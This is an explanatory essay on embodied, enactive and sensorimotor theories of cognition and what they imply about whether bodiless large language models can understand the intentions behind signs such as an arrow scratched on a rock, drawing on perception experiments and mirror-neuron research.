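# Embodied and Enactive Theories of Cognition and Machine Understanding

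## What is being asked, and which theories are involved

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which features of the body beyond the brain shape cognition or are part of it. Its advocates oppose the view, which came to dominate the field from the 1950s, that the mind is a kind of computer in the skull that takes in signals from the senses, transforms inner symbols according to rules and sends commands to the muscles. Enactivism, a close relative, treats cognition as an organism's activity in regulating its dealings with its surroundings, and rejects the idea that the organism must first build an inner model of a ready-made world. Philosophers and psychologists developed both views for animals and people. The dispute has since reached artificial intelligence, because a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, has no body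 in any ordinary sense but still gives competent answers about bodies, tools and people.

Understanding what somebody meant by a drawing, a sign or a tool is a hard case for these theories. The maker is usually absent, so the observer can't watch or interact with a living body and has only the traces it left. If the observer's own body is still part of understanding those traces, an AI system without a body lacks that understanding, however well it scores on tests, but if a body is only one way to reach it, the system may have reached it another way.

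### An arrow on a rock

A walker reaches a fork and finds an arrow scratched on a rock beside the path, pointing left. Whoever made it has gone.

A groove that starts deep on the right and fades out on the left suggests that someone pulled a stone quickly across the rock from right to left. The aim that governed the stroke is a motor intention. A design intention is what a maker means a thing to be for, and this arrow was meant to mark a route. The maker also had a communicative intention, which was for passers-by to learn something, perhaps that the left-hand path leads to a hut, partly by recognising that somebody was trying to tell them.

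An observer can understand any one of these without understanding the others. A forensic examiner might reconstruct every stroke of an arrow without knowing what arrows are for. A walker who sees at once that the arrow is a waymark may not know whether it marks the way to the hut or to the nearest water, and one who gets the message right need not know whether the maker was left-handed. A sign's purpose and message are closely related because signs are for communicating. A hammer, however, is designed for driving nails and usually carries no message.

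A representation is a state or object that stands for something and can do so wrongly. If the arrow on the rock points left and the hut lies to the right, the arrow is wrong, and so is the belief of the walker who trusted it. An artefact is an object that somebody deliberately made or altered for some use. A deer's hoofprint is not an artefact, although it is good evidence that a deer went by. A crack that frost left in the shape of an arrow is not an artefact either, although a walker might well follow it. Whether somebody meant the mark on the rock to be understood therefore depends on how the mark came about, which its shape may not reveal.

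The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* reports a distinction that the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa rely on. They take the content of thoughts to be original, and the content of words, maps and signs to derive from somebody's thoughts. On that view, the scratches that form the arrow point left only because people who think about directions use them that way. The theories disagree about how thoughts get their own content.

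### Four theories in outline

Embodied cognition in the broad sense emerged in the 1980s from James Gibson's ecological psychology and Maurice Merleau-Ponty's philosophy of lived experience. Its main proponents include George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, Margaret Wilson, Shaun Gallagher and Larry Shapiro. It is more a research programme than a single doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups its claims under three themes: that the kind of body an organism has limits the concepts it can acquire, that cognitive science should replace talk of symbols and inference with something better suited to bodies, and that the body is literally part of the cognitive system. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

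Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, divide the programme into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a high-level achievement such as understanding a sentence consists partly in activity of brain areas that normally handle sensing and moving, so everything that matters still happens in the brain. The strong form adds the body outside the brain, including anatomy, posture, movement and even the gut. They illustrate it with the position of the eyes. Human eyes face forward, and their fields of view overlap across about 135 degrees, where depth perception is good. A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head and overlap across only 65 to 80 degrees, but the horse can see almost everything around it. Anatomy therefore shapes what each animal perceives. A critic will reply that it does so by determining which signals reach the brain, and that nobody ever denied this.

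Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë introduced sensorimotor theory in a 2001 paper, and Noë extended it in a 2004 book. According to the theory, perceiving is a skill of exploration that rests on sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful relations between an agent's movements and the resulting sensory changes. It is mainly a theory of perception, and how much it can explain about purposes and messages is an open question.

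Autopoietic enactivism starts from the living organism. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch founded the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo later developed its biological side. "Autopoiesis" is the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself, as a bacterium does through constant exchange with its surroundings. According to Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, the central thesis is that the organisation that makes a system alive also makes it capable of cognition. This thesis leads to the idea of sense-making, in which an agent evaluates its surroundings by what they mean for its own continued existence or way of life.

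Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set out radical enactivism in a 2013 book, and Anthony Chemero is an ally. They deny that basic minds have content, meaning that an animal can perceive without being in any state that represents the world, truly or falsely, as being a certain way. In their view, content comes later, when people master public symbols.

Ward, Villalobos and Silverman (2017), in *Introduction*, count the sensorimotor, autopoietic and radical views as the three main varieties of enactivism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson and Di Paolo expand the core ideas of the 1991 book, whereas the sensorimotor and radical versions bring in ideas from elsewhere. Gonçalves denies that radical enactivism is a variety of enactivism at all, because he regards it as a polemic against representation with no positive account of how cognition works. That seems a little unfair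 to Chemero, who does offer a positive account in terms of skilled interaction, but it is a useful caution that refuting inner representations does not by itself explain understanding.

A fielder catching a high ball illustrates the dispute over representation. On the classical explanation, the fielder's brain estimates the ball's speed and angle, computes where it will land and directs the legs there. Gonçalves counters with the finding, often cited by enactivists, that fielders seem to run so that the image of the ball keeps a constant velocity in their visual field. A player who does this reaches the right place without calculating where it is. This explanation does not work for the arrow, because the walker cannot see the hut and the arrow may point the wrong way. Radical enactivists can accept this, since a scratched arrow is a public symbol, but then their boldest claim does not cover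 the message on the rock.

### What would count as understanding

Asking whether bodies matter to understanding requires some account of what understanding is. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a framework for stating such accounts without choosing among them. They propose that every claim about understanding has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T a target, and that both must be specified. S might be LLMs as a class, one trained model, a model with a search tool, or a model and a person working as a unit. In the arrow example, T might be the stroke, the purpose or the message, and a system could understand one of these and not another. S can also be a person and T an AI system, so the framework also covers interpretability, the research that explains an AI system's behaviour by what happens inside it.

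The framework has two core accounts. On a model-based account, understanding depends on the system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. On an ability-based account, it depends on what the system can do. Either account can also include extra requirements, such as a causal history in which the model or ability came about through the right sort of connection with T, or an experience in which the system feels something relevant.

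Chen and colleagues apply these to two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed falls and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, which gives about 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula ignores air resistance, which slowed the objects in the table, so LOOK-UP can be more accurate within the table's range. On the imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. Chen and colleagues stipulate these percentages so that the score favours LOOK-UP while the inner structure favours EQUATION.

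On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP, because it contains the dependence of distance on time and LOOK-UP contains only a list. On an ability-based account, LOOK-UP understands them better if the ability in question is doing well on this test. But few AI researchers would stop at this test. They would try new cases, such as a fall of two and a half seconds, for which the table has no entry. EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing, so an account that considers generalisation also favours EQUATION.

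A requirement about causal history complicates the verdict. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, the system is very well connected to particular falls. That may be enough for it to understand those conditions, but it is surely too little for it to understand gravity. Chen and colleagues do not specify EQUATION's history, but they note that its success is itself evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point. Requirements about experience do not distinguish between the two systems.

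Real systems, like those in thought experiments, can score well without capturing the underlying structure. Chen and colleagues cite a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets.

A look-up table for trail signs could pair each familiar mark with the turn a walker should take. It would work on most paths, but would fail on a question such as what the maker would have scratched if the bridge on the left-hand path had been down. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to questions of this kind, about what would have happened had things been different. They are a good test of understanding intentions, because a maker with another aim or other beliefs would have left another mark.

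Embodied theories are relevant to the framework mainly because of the role it gives to causal history. Some philosophers argue that an LLM can refer to Napoleon or to strawberries because it learned from texts by people who stood in the right causal relation to them. Critics reply that the right connection requires sensorimotor grounding, which links words to the system's own perception and action, or communicative intentions, which they say LLMs lack. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a body's interactions with the world as one way to provide that history.

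Proponents of stronger embodied and enactive theories should object to having their views classified under history, because this turns a claim about what understanding is into a claim about where it comes from. They hold that the body still plays a part in understanding after learning is done. Newen and Gallagher call a cognitive phenomenon enacted if it consists at least partly in the agent's behavioural abilities or dispositions. This is an ability-based account, but the abilities are bodily ones that no written test exercises. A defender of strong embodiment might instead extend the model-based account so that "inside the system" includes muscles and posture. Autopoietic enactivism is the hardest to classify. Self-maintenance could count as an internal property, but it matters because the system has something to lose, and none of the four headings was designed to cover that.

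### Part of it, needed for it, or a help

Writers often run together three claims about the body's role. An earlier entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011), does so in its very definition, which requires only that the body play a "significant causal or physically constitutive role". The claims are these:

- The constitutive claim: bodily activity is part of what understanding is.
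- The acquisition claim: a system needs a body to come to understand, though the understanding may afterwards do without it.
- The helping claim: a body makes understanding quicker, easier or more accurate, and other routes exist.

Most of the literature distinguishes only between constitutive and causal claims, and treats the last two claims as causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. The oven is still indispensable. Likewise, a body could be indispensable to understanding without being part of it, so proof that understanding cannot arise without a body would not establish the constitutive claim.

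Two cases illustrate the difference between how a mental capacity is acquired and what constitutes it. Chen and colleagues suppose that a person can build an inner model of love only by having loved. They suggest that even then, the resulting model may constitute the understanding, with the experience as its necessary cause. Gonçalves discusses the conjecture that the human capacity for grief and heartbreak evolved from the machinery of physical pain. If it did, bodily pain is part of the origin of emotional pain, but on a view that locates cognition in the brain, it is not part of emotional pain now.

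The three claims predict different things about people or systems that lack a bodily capacity, and the timing of the loss matters.

| Claim | Capacity lost after learning | Capacity never present |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Understanding goes with it | Understanding never arises |
| Acquisition | Understanding stays | Understanding never arises |
| Helping | Understanding stays, perhaps slower or less accurate | Understanding arises, perhaps later or with more examples |

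Real evidence is rarely so clear, and much of it is correlational. Newen and Gallagher cite the finding that hearing "kick", "pick" or "lick" goes with activity in the brain's areas for the foot, the hand and the mouth. That result fits all three claims, but it also fits the possibility that the activity is only a by-product. Interference experiments, in which people's hands are busy while they interpret something, can rule out the by-product explanation. If performance only dips, though, the helping claim is enough to explain it. Even a complete collapse would not establish the constitutive claim, because cutting off the blood supply also stops thought and no one concludes that blood is part of understanding. Supporting the constitutive claim requires evidence that a particular change in bodily activity brings a matching change in what the person understands.

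Adams and Aizawa argue that it is a fallacy to infer that a process is part of cognition from the fact that it is causally coupled with cognition. A bowling ball's spin does not extend into the alley just because the ball grips it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that defenders mean more than any causal link. Someone who thinks by writing, for example, repeatedly thinks, scribbles and rereads, and the paper is part of this loop but the scratching sound of the pencil is not. This reply distinguishes some causes from others, but it does not explain why being part of a loop should make something part of the understanding, when a tool in constant use would fit the same description.

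Philosophers also argue from imagined beings. A "pure thinker" would think without any senses, and if such a being is possible, neither sensing nor a history of sensing is necessary for thought. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, contrasts it with Uriah Kriegel's character Zoe, who keeps some capacity to process sensory information and had sensory experiences in the past. Zoe challenges the view that thought consists in present sensory experience, but not the acquisition claim. The pure thinker would threaten both, though Chalmers concedes that some theorists will deny that such a being could think. The argument also addresses only sensing, while most embodied theorists care at least as much about movement.

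LLMs look like the experiment that philosophers could only imagine, since they fit the right-hand column of the table more completely than any human being, who always has some body. But people with bodies wrote the text that LLMs learn from. If an LLM turns out to understand the arrow, that would count against the claim that a system needs a body of its own to understand, but not against the weaker claim that someone had to have a body for the system to understand.

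The answer need not be the same for all three intentions. The walker's own hand might be part of seeing how the groove was cut but play no part in knowing that the path leads to a hut. Years of handling tools might be necessary for acquiring the idea that a thing is for something, but play no further role once the idea is acquired. An experiment on the direction of pen strokes is evidence about how messages are understood only if someone can show that understanding the message depends on understanding how the strokes were made.

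## What sensorimotor contingency theory claims, and how far it reaches

Someone looking at a tomato receives light only from its front, yet sees a whole tomato. The usual explanation is that the brain builds an inner model of the object and supplies the missing part. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, think this explains very little, because it doesn't explain how having the model amounts to seeing. They hold that seeing is a skill of exploration. On this view, the back of the tomato seems to be there because the perceiver knows, without thinking about it, that leaning to one side would bring more of it into view.

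### Two kinds of contingency, and mastery of both

Some sensorimotor contingencies depend on the sense organ. Whatever the perceiver is looking at, the image slides across the retina when the eyes turn, expands when the perceiver walks forward, and disappears during a blink. Blinking does not affect a sound, but turning the head changes the interval between the sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. O'Regan and Noë hold that these differences are what make seeing unlike hearing, since nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as visual or auditory. They compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has scrambled the control cables. The engineers cannot tell at first which dial belongs to the camera and which to the sonar, but they can work it out by pulling levers and watching how the dials change.

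Other contingencies depend on the object. As the perceiver walks around the tomato, its outline stays roughly round and the stalk may pass out of sight, whereas a plate's outline narrows to an ellipse as the perceiver's viewpoint drops. People with normal sight hardly notice such changes. A patient who was born blind with cataracts and later gained sight through surgery was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned. People can also discover these shapes by touch, but the rules are different because a hand has no point of view and can close around most of a tomato at once.

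O'Regan and Noë go further and identify the visual quality of a shape with all the changes the shape would undergo if it or the perceiver moved. One of their examples is a straight line, which they treat as infinitely long. When the eye moves along the line, the same receptors stay under the image and the input does not change, but when the eye moves off the line, the input changes a great deal. This would hold even if the optic nerve were thoroughly scrambled, so the rule is a property of straight lines, not of how the brain encodes them.

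Perceiving also requires "mastery" of the rules. A missile's guidance system has mastery, in a modest sense, if it corrects the missile's course properly when the target's image drifts to the right or shrinks. If the guidance system breaks but the camera keeps recording, the missile still receives the information but no longer has mastery. In people, mastery is know-how. Hardly anyone could list the ways a curved surface's appearance changes as their eyes move over it, but people notice when new glasses slightly alter those changes.

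To see something, a perceiver must be using this know-how at the time. A person who knows how tomatoes look but has none in front of her is not seeing one. To be aware of what she sees, a perceiver must also use it in thinking, planning or speaking. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and becomes aware of the colour when she uses it in one of these ways.

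### How an agent could work out the dimension of space

The straight-line example suggests that an agent might learn something about the world without first knowing how its own sensors work. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned this idea into a calculation in *Is There Something Out There?*. Their agent starts with no notion of space and estimates how many dimensions its space has, using only the commands it sends out and the inputs it gets back.

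Let M stand for the motor commands, E for the state of the surroundings and S for the sensory inputs. Then S = φ(M, E), where the agent does not know the function φ. For small changes,

dS = A dM + B dE

where the matrix A records how each input responds to each command, and B how each input responds to each change outside. The agent first moves while the surroundings keep still, and counts the independent ways in which its inputs can change. Call that number a. It then keeps still while the surroundings move, and gets a second number, b. The third number, c, is the count when both may move. If the two sets of changes had nothing in common, c would equal a + b. Any shortfall is the number of independent changes that could have come about either way:

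d = a + b − c

These shared changes are the ones that either the agent or its environment can make and the other can cancel. If all the lamps in a room shift a little to the left, the agent can recover its earlier input by shifting left too. It cannot do so if only one lamp moves, and no rearrangement of the lamps will undo the effect of closing its eyelids. The agent can cancel only a displacement of the whole scene relative to itself. The rules for such displacements are properties of space, and are the same for every lamp and sensor.

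In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues ran a version of this on a simulated rat's head. The head had 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two sound sensors and eight whiskers, and the program scrambled these 90 signals into 300 inputs. Its surroundings consisted of nine light sources.

- With the surroundings still, the algorithm found 14 independent changes. Six came from the position and orientation of the head. Each eye added three for its direction and one for the amount of light it let in.
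- With the head still, it found 27, since each of the nine lights could move in three directions.
- Together, the two sets contained only 35 independent changes, not 41.

So d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. Philipona and colleagues got the 35 by combining the first two sets of data, without a third run in which the head and lights both moved. For small movements, this gives the same count. The answer is six rather than three because the calculation counts the ways a rigid body can move, and in three-dimensional space it can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. On a flat surface the answer would be three, because a body can slide in two directions and turn about one axis. The algorithm also found the commands that produced these movements. When it issued them, the head moved as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had made the eyes roll and the eyelids open and close.

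This is good evidence that the dependencies between movement and sensation contain information about space, but it doesn't show whether animals extract it this way. The experimenters also held the lights still for the algorithm's first count, and an animal has nobody to do that. The result doesn't guarantee that there is a space to discover, either. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* argues that spatial notions can emerge wherever some sensory changes can be cancelled, whether or not physical space exists. Terekhov and O’Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, describe an agent in a universe without space that arrives at the same notion of rigid displacement as an agent in ours.

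### Four things a contingency can be

The rat's head moved at random. Animals mostly do not, and the 2001 theory used one word both for what would happen if an animal moved and for what happens when it moves as it usually does. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran separated these in 2013. As Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, reports their scheme, it has four structures. Here they are for the walker from the fork in the path, who is now running a finger over the scratched arrow:

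- The sensorimotor environment is the set of immediate effects that movements would have on the senses, whichever movements the agent goes on to make. It includes what the finger would feel if it slid a centimetre in any direction.
- The sensorimotor habitat is the set of patterns the agent actually produces over time, once its brain and body are part of the loop. Perhaps this walker tends to rub back and forth.
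- A sensorimotor coordination is a pattern that works by some standard, such as keeping the fingertip in the groove while following it.
- A sensorimotor strategy is a set of coordinations, such as following the groove and pressing at intervals to find the deeper end.

Physics is enough to specify the first of these, but the second also requires knowledge of the agent. The third adds a standard of success. That standard comes from the person exploring the groove, who wants to stay in it, and it may be quite different from what the person who cut the groove intended.

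### The evidence from perception

O'Regan and Noë claim that their theory brings together results that otherwise look unrelated. They warn that these results are not a test of the theory, because they regard it as a general framework and think that nobody can verify a framework directly. Even so, the results fit some versions of the theory better than others.

Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment with kittens is about learning. They linked kittens in pairs so that one walked and the other rode, and only the walking kitten's view changed with its own movements. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparent drop that sighted animals normally avoid. Pak reports that a kitten had to have moved by itself to learn to recognise the edge. This supports the acquisition claim, but the experiment did not test whether movement is still part of seeing once the kitten has learned. A kitten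 that is carried also has less reason to pay attention, which could account for some of the difference.

Sensory substitution comes closer to supporting the constitutive claim. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a television camera to an array of vibrators, 400 of them in one version, which pressed a coarse image onto a blind person's back. Users mostly failed to identify objects while the camera was fixed, but began to succeed when they controlled it themselves. With practice, they perceived the objects as out in the room instead of on their skin, and they could move the array from the back to the forehead without relearning. When somebody zoomed the camera without warning, one well-trained user threw up his arms and leaned backwards to avoid something that seemed to be approaching from the front, although the vibrators were on his back.

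O'Regan and Noë conclude that these people see, though poorly. Bach-y-Rita put "see" in quotation marks, partly because users felt nothing when the device showed them pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë answer that the users had formed those attachments through other senses. The comparison between the fixed and the moving camera matters most here, because the skin and the vibrators were the same in both cases. But the difference could also have a more modest explanation. Moving the camera gives the user more views of an object, in an order the user can predict, so the brain has better material for an inference. A fairer comparison would play one user's camera movements back to a second user who sat still.

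Charles Lenay built a simpler device with one light sensor, worn on the forefinger. It beeps or vibrates when the finger points straight at a lamp. Users find the lamp's direction by sweeping the finger sideways, and its distance by moving the finger in an arc. They soon report sensing an object in front of them, even when the device is silent. The sensorimotor account can explain this because users still know what signal a small movement would produce. It is harder to explain if experience simply follows the current stimulus.

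Experiments on ordinary vision provide evidence both for and against the theory. Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan asked people to learn three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, and made each symbol vanish as soon as the eyes moved. Learning took hundreds of trials, and afterwards people often failed to recognise a symbol shown only half a degree from where they had learned it. But people can also pick a target picture out of a series shown at one picture every 125 milliseconds, which leaves no time for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë suggest that people do this by spotting a few familiar features, and doubt that it is seeing in the normal sense. Most people would call it seeing, however, and a theory of vision should not have to redefine the word to fit the result.

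After 18 days in reversing spectacles, one man correctly saw traffic passing on the right-hand side of the street, but the number plates still looked like mirror writing. If vision came from a single inner picture, both should have returned to normal together. The delay makes sense if vision consists of many skills learned separately, because reading a plate is a different skill from judging where a car is. This seems to be about the best evidence for mastery as O'Regan and Noë describe it, because the man's experience changed skill by skill while the optics stayed the same.

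Research on change blindness bears mainly on how much detail the brain stores. In one flight-simulator study, two of eight experienced commercial pilots landed straight through a large jet in plain view on the runway. O'Regan and Noë take such failures as a sign that perceivers keep no detailed copy of the scene and instead use the world as an "outside memory", which they consult when needed. Benjamin Tatler's experiment, in a commentary printed with O'Regan and Noë's paper, limits this claim. He switched off the lights while people were making tea. They could accurately report what they had been looking at when the room went dark, but not what they had looked at just before that. So some picture-like record survives after the scene disappears, if only until the next glance.

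### Objections to the theory of perception

A paralysed person can see, and a dreamer can have vivid experiences with closed eyes. O'Regan and Noë reply to these objections that their theory never made movement itself a condition of experience. It requires knowing how movement would change sensation, which a paralysed person can know provided she once had some control over what she saw. This answers the objection about paralysis, but only by making actual movement something that perception needed in the past. Veijo Virsu and Simo Vanni make this point in their commentary, arguing that movement may have shaped the visual system during evolution and childhood without leaving anything "motor" in how it now works.

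The theory's two founders later disagreed about how perception depends on action. According to Vernazzani's *The Structure of Sensorimotor Explanation*, Noë insists that perceiving is acting, while O'Regan requires only that the perceiver has acted before and can act again. O'Regan's version is much easier to defend, but it makes the constitutive claim depend on a stored skill, and a critic will say that skills are stored in the brain.

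Dreams are harder for the theory to explain. The psychologist Antti Revonsuo argues that they prove the brain alone is sufficient for the full range of conscious experience. O'Regan and Noë point out that the details of dreams are unstable. For example, the writing on a card changes each time the dreamer looks at it. They suggest that the visual system cannot hold a scene steady without the world to refer to. This may well explain how dreaming differs from seeing, but in offering it they also concede that the dreamer experiences something when there is no card to explore.

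The philosopher of mind Ned Block argues that O'Regan and Noë mistake the causes and effects of visual experience for what constitutes it. On his view, light causes the experience, and the experience causes behaviour. He imagines someone who is paralysed and almost blind, whose remaining sensorimotor contingencies are so simple that a programmer could put them on a laptop. On their theory, the laptop would then have to share the person's visual experience, which is absurd.

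O'Regan and Noë answer that the laptop would contain the rules but would not have mastered them, since it has no body through which to become familiar with the effects of moving. They also compare two people wearing identical reversing spectacles, one who has adapted to them and one who has just put them on. The same movements bring both people the same inputs, but their experiences differ, so the contingencies alone cannot be the experience. This reply is fair as an answer to the laptop example but weaker against the charge that prompted it. The two wearers differ in what one of them has learned, and Block can place that learning in the wearer's head, between input and output, where he said the experience was.

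They also compare seeing to dancing with a partner. A dancer's brain activity is necessary for the dance but is not the dance itself, and the same posture can belong to two different dances. Likewise, they say, the same brain state could underlie two different experiences if the surroundings responded differently. The comparison explains their view well, but Block disputes that experience requires a responsive world, while nobody doubts that partner dancing requires a partner. To settle the dispute, someone would have to find two people whose brains were in the same state and whose experiences differed only because of what lay outside their brains. Nobody has done so, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

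Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio object that a robot that played good table tennis would meet all the theory's conditions, and that such robots already existed. O'Regan and Noë think those robots too simple, but they accept that a robot would have at least primitive visual experiences if it had mastered its sensorimotor contingencies and used them to deal with the world in a thoughtful, adaptable way. On this theory, a perceiver needs a body that moves and senses, but the body need not be alive. Autopoietic enactivists would disagree, because they tie cognition to the organisation of living things.

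**Description without explanation.** Even someone who accepts that the contingencies are real may ask what they explain. Vernazzani calls this the "mere description worry". In its standard form, the theory explains perception by bringing it under laws, as a physicist might explain an orbit, but leaves open what in the animal makes the laws hold. O'Regan and Noë partly accept this worry. They compare themselves to Michael Faraday, whose idea of a field of force, they say, was less a theory than a new way of defining force. However, physicists went on to derive precise predictions from fields, and the sensorimotor theory is still far from doing the same. It can be tested, though. In *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore (2001) welcomed it as the best attempt so far to explain visual consciousness without an inner theatre, and suggested three tests.

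Vernazzani's own remedy is to add mechanisms to the laws, and work on honeybees suggests how this could be done. Mandyam Srinivasan and his colleagues had bees fly down a corridor with vertical markers on both walls. Changing the spacing of the markers on one side made the bees fly nearer to one wall. After controlling for contrast, the researchers found that the bees were responding to the apparent movement of the markers. They then modelled a motion-detecting circuit from known bee anatomy, and recordings from an immobilised bee matched the model's predictions. Pak recasts this work as a sensorimotor explanation and draws a general method from it, which is to identify a habit, find which contingency the animal relies on, and then look for the mechanism. Srinivasan did not describe his work in those terms, so although it shows that contingencies can guide a search for mechanisms, it does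 not show that researchers need the theory to find them.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposes a mechanism for how this mastery works in people. In his predictive version of the theory, the brain has a model that predicts how its sensory signals would change under many possible movements, including movements the person never makes. The tomato seems to have a back because the model contains a rich set of these predictions about it. Researchers can then look for mastery in the brain. This version also accommodates the dreamer and the paralysed person, since both still have the model. But O'Regan and Noë set out to do without an inner model, and in Seth's version the body's present contribution is again mainly causal.

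That may be a smaller concession than it sounds. Noë wrote in 2004 that the role of representations needed to be reconsidered, but he did not claim that vision had none, and O'Regan has said that he has nothing against them as such. They objected to detailed inner pictures and to the assumption that having one would explain experience. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick had used their own missile example to argue for a middle course. Real cruise missiles respond continuously to the terrain below them, but they also compare it with stored maps, and it would be odd to deny that the maps represent anything.

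### What the arrow looks and feels like, and what it means

If any version of the theory survives these challenges, it explains rather well how the walker perceives the arrow as a groove in a rock. When she tilts her head, the shadow in the groove widens or disappears. Her finger drops at the edge and rises as the groove gets shallower towards the left. Her mastery of these changes lets her see a cut in the surface where someone else might see a dark stripe.

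Frost could leave a crack that matches the scratched arrow in every detail of depth and edge. Each movement of eye or hand would have the same effect on the senses in both cases, so the walker's mastery of the two would be identical. Yet only the scratched arrow was meant as a sign. Conversely, an arrow painted on a smooth board feels nothing like a groove and catches the light differently, but it can carry the same message.

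Roberts (2010), in *Understanding "sensorimotor understanding"*, offers a richer account of mastery, but it does not close the gap. He argues that perceivers exercise mastery when they plan and select intentional actions, and that contingencies concern the ways exploration can reveal an object, not relations between movements and bare sensory inputs. This ties mastery to purposes and to things in the world, but the purposes are the perceiver's. A walker who plans to trace the groove, or to photograph it in low sun, is using her sensorimotor understanding as Roberts describes, and may still have no idea that the groove is a waymark.

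Widening the notion of a contingency again, as some do to include the uses of objects and the results of whole plans, would not explain what the arrow means. On the wider notion, following the arrow is a movement with a lawful result if walkers who turn left reach a hut. But if the maker was mistaken and the left-hand path ends in a bog, the regularity connects the arrow with the bog, although the maker meant the hut. And if the frost crack happens to point towards the hut, following it brings walkers there just as reliably, although nobody made it to direct them.

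The motor intention is a partial exception. If the walker has scratched stones herself, she has learned how a hand's speed and pressure change the mark it leaves. This is a full sensorimotor contingency, though it concerns making marks rather than looking at them. She could use it to judge that somebody pulled a stone quickly from right to left. But that judgment goes beyond the theory of perception, because she has to suppose that another person made the mark and apply what she knows of her own movements to theirs.

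## How shared bodies and live interaction help us understand actions

According to the shared-body hypothesis, an observer understands an action by using the capacities they would use to perform it, so someone who sees a hand close around a cup draws on those that enable her to pick up cups.

In the strong form of the hypothesis, these capacities are necessary, so a person who could not perform an action could not properly understand it. In the weak form, they only help, perhaps when the view is poor, and people can also recognise actions by sight alone. The weak form is the helping claim applied to watching others, while the strong form could be either the constitutive or the acquisition claim.

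Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, points out that researchers have used "action understanding" to mean perceiving an action, identifying its goal, or working out what the actor intends in a particular context. For example, an observer may see that a hand is gripping a cup by the rim, that it is about to lift the cup, and that the person is clearing the table. Evidence about how people recognise the grip is not evidence about how they know the person is clearing the table.

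### Mirror neurons and direct matching

In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and his colleagues reported that some neurons in the macaque's premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, fired both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do so. These soon became known as mirror neurons. Some respond only if the monkey sees the grip it would use itself, such as thumb against forefinger. Others respond to looser matches, such as grasping with the whole hand or the mouth. In people, most of the evidence is indirect. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and the twitch is larger if the person is watching somebody else use the same muscle. Early imaging studies found a much weaker response to an artificial hand than to a real one, so people may interpret a robot's movements differently from a person's.

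Motor simulation is an observer's use of her own movement system while perceiving someone else's action or its traces, and mirror neurons seemed to be its mechanism. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues proposed that these neurons work by direct matching. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) breaks direct matching down into two steps. First, the observer's brain translates the movement she sees into the commands that would produce it with the same part of her own body. Her brain then uses these simulated commands to retrieve what she achieves when she issues them herself. On this account, she knows what the other person is doing without inference, because she knows what she does when she moves that way.

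Rizzolatti's group claimed that only matching gives an immediate understanding of an action that goes beyond what it looks like, though they did not deny that people can recognise actions by sight alone. This distinction makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can always say that someone who names an action correctly still lacks the deeper understanding. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) mention a bolder claim, that simulation alone is sufficient for understanding.

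The motor response might also come too late to explain how the observer understands the action. Pomiechowska and Csibra describe an alternative in which the observer interprets the action first, and the motor system then responds to that interpretation. Similarly, seeing a familiar object can bring its name to mind, but nobody thinks people recognise the object by its name. To decide between these possibilities, researchers need to compare people who differ in what their bodies can do and measure how well they understand the actions they see.

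### What dancers and basketball players see

Calvo-Merino, Glaser and colleagues (2005), in *Action Observation and Acquired Motor Skills*, scanned the brains of ten dancers from London's Royal Ballet, nine professional performers of capoeira (a Brazilian mixture of dance and martial art) and ten men with no expertise in either. All of them watched the same three-second clips of ballet and capoeira moves. A choreographer had matched each of 12 ballet moves with a capoeira move similar in speed, direction and body parts used.

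The ballet dancers' premotor and parietal areas responded more to ballet than to capoeira, and the capoeira performers showed the reverse. In the untrained men, these areas responded about equally to both. Since everyone saw the same films, the difference must come from the viewers. But dancers also see far more of their own style than any other, so the cause could be visual familiarity. Calvo-Merino and colleagues reply that the effect appeared in motor areas and not in the visual areas that familiarity usually influences. They also cite early results from female ballet dancers, who train alongside men and so regularly see male-only moves without performing them. The women's left parietal response was weaker to those moves than to moves that women perform.

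That is a fairly good answer about familiarity, but a bigger gap is that the data don't show who understood the movements better, because viewers only rated how tiring each movement looked. Calvo-Merino and colleagues suggest that the brain understands actions by motor simulation, but their results fit equally well with the alternative that a dancer recognises a familiar step and then responds to it.

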